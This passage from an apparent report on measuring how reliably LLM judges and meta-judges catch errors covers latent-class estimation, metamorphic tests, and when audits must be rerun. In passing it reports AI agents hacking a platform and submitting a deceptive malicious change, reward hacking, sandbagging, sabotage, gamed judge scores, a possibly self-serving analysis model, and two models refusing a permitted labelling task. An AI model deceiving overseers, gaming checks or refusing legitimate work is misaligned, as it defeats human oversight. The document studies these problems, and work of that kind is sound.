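This gives 196 approval rates and only 42 unknowns, but the rates alone don't determine the unknowns. The same rates would result if every system were somewhat better and every judge somewhat stricter. Jain and colleagues therefore penalize solutions that differ from the known values for the labelled systems.

Without labels, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. When five of the six systems had labels, the estimate for the remaining one was off by 1.2 points on average. That error is small, but the systems were also similar. Five had between 92.8 and 95.4 percent valid feedback, and the other had 86.5 percent. Predicting each system's share from the average of the other five, with no judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average, so the judges' verdicts roughly halved the error.

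The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, and Ameur and colleagues show how badly it can fail when they differ. It also corrects only the overall rate, so a team could learn that 7 percent of the feedback is invalid but not which items are.

### Putting limits on the error rates

With few labels, the estimated error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to plausible intervals calculated from the labels. The method then looks for the failure rate, and the two judge error rates within those intervals, that best explain both the human labels and the much larger set of unlabelled verdicts.

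Suppose people have labelled 20 false passes and the meta-judge flagged 14 of them. The method would restrict the catch rate to a 75 percent interval, from about 57 to 79 percent. More labels narrow the interval.

This reduces the effect of chance but can introduce bias, because the true rate may lie outside the interval. If the intervals are accurate, that happens about a quarter of the time for each rate, so at least one of the two is outside almost half the time. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to 9 percent lower than competing methods, and up to 30 percent lower in a version that treats verdicts with different levels of judge confidence separately. A 30 percent reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16 percent smaller, which helps when labels are scarce but doesn't replace them. The unlabelled flags show only how often the meta-judge flags something,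 so nearly all the evidence about the catch rate still comes from those 20 false passes.

A simpler calculation puts the ends of each range into the Rogan-Gladen equation. If the catch rate is between 50 and 80 percent and the false-alarm rate is between 3 and 7 percent, a flagged share of 11.5 percent implies a base rate between 6 and 18 percent. This range is wide, but it contains the true base rate if both assumed ranges are correct.

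### Choosing which cases people check

*AURA* tries to identify which individual verdicts are wrong. It is designed for judges that choose the better of two answers, and estimates the probability that a person would agree with each choice. An existing model of human preferences first turns each pair of answers into a list of numbers. A small network then learns from the human-checked cases which of the judge's choices people tend to reject.

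*AURA* adjusts each estimate using similar cases. If a choice has a 50 percent probability of being right, *AURA* might raise that to 60 percent because the choice resembles confirmed good ones, then lower it to 54 percent because it also resembles bad ones. People check cases that are still uncertain or that would influence many others, and the process repeats until the estimates settle.

*AURA*'s selection of cases can direct scarce labels to verdicts that need correcting, but it doesn't measure how many errors remain, because the selected cases are not a random sample. It may never select an error that closely resembles correct cases. The paper proves that the estimates converge under certain conditions, but estimates can converge on a wrong answer.

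A valid measurement still requires selecting cases at random, and selecting suspicious cases more often may make it only slightly more precise. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, giving every case the same chance of selection produced a variance only 7.7 percent higher than the best possible selection did.

Stopping an audit as soon as the results look good also distorts the estimate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95 percent interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 percent of the audits. A wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5 percent.

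### Estimating error rates with no labels

Without labels, the only evidence of the judges' errors is how their verdicts agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate the error rates of several observers from their answers alone. Their method treats the correct label for each item as a hidden (latent) class. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. Then it recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

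Two judges produce four combinations of pass and fail. The shares of these combinations add up to 1, so without labels the verdicts provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the share of correct outputs and two error rates for each judge), so many different sets of error rates would fit the data equally well.

| Design | Numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one set of outputs | 1 | 3 |
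| Two judges, one set | 3 | 5 |
| Three judges, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Two judges, two sets | 6 | 6 |

With three judges, the numbers match, and a solution exists if the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. This means that, among wrong outputs, one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, and the same holds among correct outputs. The judges then agree more often than chance only because each of them tracks the truth. For judges 1 and 2, take the share of outputs that both pass and subtract the product of their pass rates. The result is

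c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂

where J is the share of correct outputs that a judge passes minus the share of wrong ones. Three judges give three such equations, and the frequency with which all three pass the same output supplies the last piece. The method also has to assume that the judges do better than guessing. Otherwise, swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data just as well.

The statisticians Hui and Walter found that two judges are enough if they grade two sets with different shares of errors. Each set provides three numbers, and each judge's error rates must be the same in both sets. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested this on census records, using two programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 95 percent interval for the share of high earners contained the true share for men and missed it by at most 0.7 percentage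 points for women. On breast cancer data, the intervals for both groups missed the true shares.

The requirement of equal error rates is hard to meet in an audit. If a team compares easy tasks with hard ones because hard tasks produce more wrong outputs, the judges' error rates will usually differ between the two groups too.

The method can also fail when outputs aren't simply correct or wrong. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality varies continuously, the Dawid-Skene model is misspecified, and fitting it yields only the closest approximation the model allows, no matter how many outputs the judges rate.

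### How shared errors distort the estimate

The most doubtful assumption is that judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges grade 1,000 outputs, half of them correct. Each judge wrongly passes 100 outputs and wrongly fails 100. Any two judges are both wrong on 120 outputs, including 100 on which all three are wrong. All three judges agree on 760 outputs, 660 correctly and 100 wrongly, and split two to one on the other 240.

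Three judges that erred independently and were 91 percent accurate would produce exactly the same pattern, with 760 unanimous verdicts and 240 splits. A latent-class method that assumes independence will therefore find a perfect fit and reach the wrong conclusions:

| | Truth | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 91% |
| Outputs on which all three are wrong | 100 | fewer than 1 |
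| Share of one judge's false passes that another would reject | 40% | 91% |

The last row shows what the catch rate would be if one of these judges audited another's passes. The true rate is 40 percent, but the method estimates 91 percent, and nothing in the verdicts reveals the error.

Real judges share many errors. One panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Running one model three times doesn't produce three independent judges either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations among repeated verdicts in every condition it tested, and it shows that these correlations make a standard latent-class model biased and overconfident.

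*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption that models' errors are independent and accepts a range rather than a single estimate. Because models share training data and methods, it allows that their errors may depend on one another in any way. Ameur and colleagues instead limit how strong the dependence can be. In one of their simulated examples, the true success rate was 52.5 percent. Assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2 percent, while allowing for the dependence present in the simulation gave a range of 41.3 to 59.7 percent. They stress that the limit has to come from human labels or another outside source, because it cannot come from the judges' verdicts.

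*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare pairs of answers, and estimates each judge's reliability from how well its preferences fit a common ranking. These estimates correlated strongly with a measure of whether a judge avoids circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer also avoids circular preferences, so the correlation does not show that the estimates measure accuracy.

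#### Why an audit of passes does not supply the data

A meta-judge that reviews only passes does not provide the data these methods need. The judge's verdict is the same in every case, so the only observed number is the share of cases the meta-judge flags, while the base rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are all unknown. Adding a second meta-judge gives three observed numbers but five unknowns.

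In theory, three meta-judges would be enough to estimate error rates without labels, but every wrong output among the passes has already misled the judge. These outputs are probably harder to catch than the average wrong output, so the meta-judges are more likely to miss the same ones.

The judge can serve as one of the three models if the other two also grade outputs that the judge failed. Those two must grade without seeing the judge's verdict, or their errors may not be independent of the judge's. The first step of the two-step audit described earlier produces suitable grades if it covers both the judge's fails and its passes.

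### What disagreement can prove

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses a more cautious method that doesn't assume independence. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 pass-fail verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least 30 errors. At least one judge has therefore made 15 or more, and its accuracy is 85 percent or lower. A team that requires both judges to be more than 85 percent accurate would know that at least one falls short.

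This conclusion is certain as long as each output is either correct or wrong, but the disagreements don't show which judge is wrong. In the earlier audit, the meta-judge flagged 690 of the judge's 6,000 passes. Each flag is a disagreement, so at least one of the two must be wrong on 345 or more passes. They therefore can't both be more than 94.25 percent accurate on these passes, but this doesn't determine the catch rate.

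For verdicts with more than two options, Corrada-Emmanuel checks every possible count of each correct answer in the key. The alarm sounds if none of these counts would let both judges meet the required accuracy. In the worked example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each graded 25 comparisons of chatbot answers as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two judges cannot both be at least 50 percent accurate on all three kinds of comparison.

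The published counts do not support that conclusion, and the alarm should not have sounded. The counts are compatible with an answer key of 4 wins for A, 16 wins for B and 5 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 would be 75, 62.5 and 100 percent accurate on the three outcomes, respectively, and the panel would be 100, 100 and 60 percent accurate. This doesn't affect the argument about pass-fail verdicts, but it is a reason to check the program before relying on it for more complicated ones.

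Agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right, since both may be wrong. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, comparing three judges that run on local computers with two commercial ones. On six of seven measures, two of the local judges' agreement with the commercial judges could not be distinguished from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. DeShong and colleagues treat this only as a reason to have experts review those two judges, which they have not yet done. Their checks also uncovered practical problems, such as truncated answers and a series of hallucination warnings from one judge that no other judge supported.

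### Testing with altered outputs

Metamorphic tests edit an output and check whether the verdict responds as it should. Renaming a variable throughout a program does not affect its correctness, so the meta-judge's decision should stay the same. If an edit adds a serious factual error, the meta-judge should not rate the output as less suspicious. These tests need no answer key because the expected response depends on the edit, not on whether the original output was correct.

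Harmless changes also give a minimum error rate. If a meta-judge changes its decision on 12 of 100 pairs, one decision in each of those 12 pairs must be wrong, so at least 12 of its 200 decisions are wrong.

*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the design of such tests. An AI agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some example inputs, then works out what the judge should be able to detect. To test a toxicity judge, the agent added insults without swear words to a neutral text about a neighborhood program, which should not lower the toxicity score. The agent has to choose different changes for other judges, since added detail may improve a summary's coverage but make it less concise.

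Each test can fail at any of three steps. The idea may not suit the judge, the edit may not make the intended change, or the expected response may not apply to that text. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time given that the earlier ones did, only 73 percent of the tests are valid. *SANE* therefore uses a panel of models to check each step separately.

*SANE* produced 3.7 times as many validated groups of tests as an earlier tool with a fixed list of tests. It found weaknesses in judges of all five qualities examined, including toxicity and professionalism, where the earlier tool found none. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by their performance on the tests for faithfulness to a source. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the earlier tool. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5,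 and the comparison covers only one of the five qualities.

This makes metamorphic tests a promising way to choose between meta-judges when labels are scarce, but the scores don't measure catch rates. A meta-judge that never flags anything passes every test in which the change is harmless. A meta-judge that treats a false claim as true can respond correctly to every edit in the test set and still uphold every output that repeats the claim.

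## Checking an automated audit once people can no longer read everything

A meta-judge's flags are also verdicts, so they need checking too. If a third model checks them, its decisions need checking as well, and so on for every model added. People can end this regress by reading enough outputs to measure the last model's errors, but not when there are too many outputs or each one is too long to read.

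### Why a third model does not end the regress

A third model that sees the earlier verdicts may accept them without question. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four judges that could use tools to gather their own evidence about an agent's work. A single false note, presented as an authority's preliminary screening, overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Simple countermeasures weakened the effect but never removed it.

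Hiding the earlier verdicts avoids this problem but doesn't supply missing evidence. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a model stronger than the agent judged whether the agent's changes to a web page were improvements. It saw the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the measured results. It accepted 40 percent of the changes that made the page worse, whereas the agent had accepted all of them when judging its own work. It also rejected 37.5 percent of the real improvements. The experiment was small, but the errors in both directions suggest that the judge needed better information rather than stricter standards.

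There may also be no stronger model to consult. Zhang argues that the strongest models probably make the errors that are hardest to recognize, and that people increasingly use these models as reviewers. The last check therefore has to be something other than another model's opinion.

### Where the chain can end

People can read a random sample of the passes that the meta-judge left alone. This gives a valid estimate of the error rate among those passes, however the models err, but a sample without errors doesn't rule out rare ones, as the rule of three shows. The readers may also disagree with each other. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) reanalyzed records of web agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. The experts agreed on 89.3 percent of the 84 runs that had two labels.

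People find more problems if they read the most suspicious cases. In an experiment by Anthropic, an automated auditing agent identified only one of three models that engaged in sabotage. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior. Suspicious cases can't replace the random sample, so an audit needs both, recorded separately.

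Cases with known answers take less human work because people label them only once. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a system that mixes a fixed set of human-labelled items into the stream and has the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Since neither the items nor their labels change, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. Li points out that, for the same reason, the fixed items cannot reveal a change in the errors in new outputs. A meta-judge could still catch 90 of 100 old planted errors while missing most of a new model's mistakes. The items must also look like ordinary work, or the meta-judge may treat them differently.

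A program can check some outputs without judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a report on failures in self-improving agents, describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that a human reviewer scored 2. The code contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, which the judge called a safety feature. A script that searches for both faults would flag them every time.

But people and programs make mistakes when they write tests. In one task that Zhang examined, a program had to find the longest run of capital letters in a text. For "Aaa" the right answer is 1, but the test listed 0 as correct because its expected answers came from a faulty reference solution. Of the task's 102 extra tests, 48 rejected correct programs. Formal proof has a similar limit, because it can guarantee only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the specification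 requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. And no program can fully check an essay or medical advice.

When people can no longer read everything, a program can still check parts of the audit. Zhang recommends fixing thresholds before seeing the data and keeping calculations in a form that anyone can rerun. Language models wrote and ran much of the code for Zhang's study, so the main numbers were recalculated from the raw logs, sometimes by a separate model that received only the data. Zhang removed the numbers that failed this check.

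### An investigation that relied on AI readers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study an incident in which its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two of the researchers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message-board entries.

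In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently directed their own subagents, and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to spot-check the results, but short excerpts made little sense without context, and the agents' reports were long and often failed to highlight the main findings. The investigators largely had to rely on the agents.

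Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a harmless-looking description. The investigators considered the analysis agent's account too lenient, as it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and made the account more lenient still. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents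 had approved the change and the code's owner might have done so too.

The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the models involved in the incident, so it was analyzing the conduct of other copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have detected any. Using a model from another company would have removed this conflict of interest, but not the other problems.

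#### Checks with known answers

The investigators could test some of the agents' work. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the point where each was written. It found the exact action for 93 messages and probably the right author for another six. A person can confirm a match by reading that part of the transcript, but a failed search may only mean that the agent didn't look hard enough. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, the investigators had traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced 6.

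The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from nearby actions whose times were known. They tested this about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbors. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. But known times tend to occur close together, so the test included few of the long gaps where estimates are least reliable.

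They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these had estimated times, and all ten estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This much smaller test is valuable because its answers came from outside the method. But with only ten estimates checked, there could still be large errors in up to about a quarter of cases.

Other questions had no answer key. For these, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior. One search found 96 cases but missed several that the investigators came across. The AI agents reduced the amount of reading, but the three investigators still did not have time to read or use much of the analysis for three of the twelve behaviors.

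### Measuring auditors of behavior

Human labels make it possible to measure how well AI reads such transcripts. METR's MALT dataset consists of transcripts of AI agents working on test tasks, and in 2025 METR had people label a subset of them for misbehavior. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) used this dataset to rerun METR's tests with two of the original auditing models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

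Agents can misbehave by reward hacking, which means trying to cheat on a task instead of completing it, or by sandbagging, which means hiding what they can do. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging.

These models audited behavior rather than verdicts, since no judge had passed the transcripts first. The measurement problem is the same, because human labels again serve as the answer key. But errors that have already misled a judge are probably harder to catch. The sandbagging cases were also mostly artificial. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning, so the catch rate for natural sandbagging could differ.

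Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are better suited to estimating how common misbehavior is than to catching every case. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates correctly flags 16,000 of them and wrongly flags 4,000 of the others. It misses 4,000 cases, which is unacceptable if each one is dangerous. But the total of 20,000 flags matches the true number of cases, because the misses and false alarms cancel out. When they don't cancel out, the Rogan-Gladen correction can adjust the total if people know the auditor's error rates.

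This advantage shrinks when misbehavior is rare. If the true false-alarm rate is 6 percent and the correction uses 5, the estimate in the example is 21 percent, close to the true figure. If only 1 percent of the transcripts contain sandbagging, the same mistake gives an estimate of 2.3 percent, more than twice the true figure.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original wording so that their results would be comparable with METR's. Wijk and colleagues had a related problem and needed OpenAI to switch off the filters that block cybersecurity content. Refusals, like unreadable replies, need to be counted separately. Otherwise, replacing the auditor with a newer model could lower the catch rate to zero without anyone noticing.

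### When the judged model changes

A catch rate measures how well a particular meta-judge catches a particular model's errors that a particular judge let through. Li measured what happens when only the judged model changes. Three judges read fixes that 35 versions of a coding agent proposed for 250 real software problems, and each project's own tests showed whether a fix worked.

The judges accepted more failed fixes from better agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2 percent of one agent's failed fixes and 69 percent of another's. When agents were compared on the same problems, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often a judge accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82 across the judges. The acceptance rate for failed fixes was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in a later test on eight versions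 of another agent.

The results do not prove that greater ability causes the change, and the tests used as the answer key contain errors. A separate model disputed the test result for 23 percent of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted, but adjusting for these disputes barely affected the pattern. A meta-judge reads the same kind of material as the judges, so a catch rate measured on one agent will probably overstate the catch rate on a more capable agent.

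Correcting the new scores with the old error rates increased the error in the measured difference between an agent and its successor in 59 of 60 comparisons. The average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. As in the formula by Ameur and colleagues, the correction divides the error from the changed rates by the share of working fixes the judge accepts minus the share of failed fixes it accepts. Each judge's median for this divisor was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied the error by about 2.6 to 5.3. Li recommends labelling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks.

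A new model can also have a habit that the judge penalizes. In Li's retail customer-service data, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the recorded outcomes, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. Claude often used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbade but the outcome measure ignored. This rule appeared in nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's rejections of Claude's successful conversations. These rejections were wrong by the answer key but defensible under the policy. Before blaming an auditor for a sudden rise in flags, a team should check whether the auditor and the key apply the same rules.

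### When the judge or the meta-judge changes

Improving the judge can lower the catch rate of an unchanged meta-judge. Suppose a judge gives 200 false passes and the meta-judge catches 120 of them, or 60 percent. An updated judge correctly rejects 100 of the 200, including 80 that the meta-judge used to catch. The meta-judge now catches 40 of the remaining 100, so its catch rate falls to 40 percent, but the errors that get past both models fall from 80 to 60. A team that tracks only the catch rate would think the update had done harm.

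The fixed cases with known answers should reveal a change in the meta-judge, provided the team knows how much the results normally vary. When Li sent the same fixes to the same judges again, between 7.6 and 11.5 percent of the verdicts changed, so a few changed verdicts on the fixed cases don't by themselves show that the meta-judge has changed. After an update, the team also has to choose the threshold again, since the new model may use the suspicion scale differently.

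### When outputs are trained or selected to pass

The catch rate can fall fastest when a system learns from the auditor's decisions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted, and measured its true accuracy against an answer key that neither the judge nor the training process used.

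After training, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72 to 94 percent, while the model's accuracy had stayed at about 20 percent. The judge rejected 35 percent of wrong answers before training and 9 percent afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, even though the training had not used their verdicts. A panel of judges from three families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, the judge's scores did not become inflated.

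Zhou deliberately prevented the model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. It was only 9 to 13 points when the model could reason step by step. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the system usually gets wrong.

Zhou found the same effect without training, when a system generated several answers and kept the one the judge preferred. Suppose a meta-judge flags 70 percent of wrong answers, and a system makes up to five attempts and submits the first one the meta-judge doesn't flag. If all five attempts are wrong and the flags are independent, the meta-judge flags all five only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). The other 83 percent of the time, the system submits a wrong answer.

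An automated system can also act on false passes in ways that are hard to notice. *The Blind Curator* (2026) studies agents that build up a library of skills and drop those that often fail. A judge that passes too many failures can stop the agent from dropping anything. In a simplified example, the agent drops any skill that succeeds less than 50 percent of the time, and one skill succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the judge passes every success and also 30 percent of failures, the recorded success rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51 percent, and the skill stays. Collecting more data would not correct this error. If the judge instead misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, and that rate was below 50 percent, the skill's recorded success rate would stay below 50 percent.

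*The Blind Curator* found that overall quality sometimes held steady after this mechanism failed, so the usual performance figures did not show the failure. It recommends injecting known defects before deployment to check whether the judge's false-pass rate is low enough.

One defense in Zhou's experiment was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when it saw an answer and was told to recalculate it. Using these stricter verdicts as the training reward prevented the inflation. This supports the two-step audit described earlier, although the judge could solve most of these problems, and each had a single exact answer. The defense will be weaker where two good answers can differ.

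### When to measure again

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working schedule in which people label about 300 explanations each week, including some the judge approved, some it sent back for revision and some it dropped. At least three people rate them, and the judge has to stay within the range of their disagreement. If it doesn't, the team adjusts the judge's rubric, reviews the new version by hand before using it, and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

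An audit can adopt the weekly sample, but it has to calculate the catch rate as well as agreement with people, and weight the flagged and unflagged passes by the size of each group. A reasonable schedule would be:

| How often | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| With every batch | Mix in cases with known answers; count flags, refusals and unreadable replies | A change in the judge or meta-judge, or a technical fault |
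| Every week | Have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged passes | The current catch rate and false-alarm rate |
| Every three months | Add recent natural errors to the test set and have a second person recheck some labels | Test cases that no longer resemble current errors, and mistakes in the key |

Combining four weekly samples makes the estimate more precise, provided that nothing important changed during the month.

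Some events call for a new measurement at once:

| Event | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A new version of the judged model, or a new kind of task | Labelled outputs from the old and new versions on the same tasks where possible |
| A new judge, or a change to its prompt or rubric | The catch rate on a new set of false passes, collected from the new judge |
| A new meta-judge, prompt or threshold | The fixed cases, the latest labelled sample and the number of refusals |
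| Training or selection that uses the judge's verdicts or the meta-judge's flags | The outputs that remain after selection, with labels that the system never sees |
| A rising pass rate with no improvement in tests or human ratings | A larger random sample of unflagged passes |

After any of these events, the team should start a new pool of labels. If the catch rate was 80 percent for three weeks and then fell to 40 in the fourth, the four-week average would still be 70 percent.
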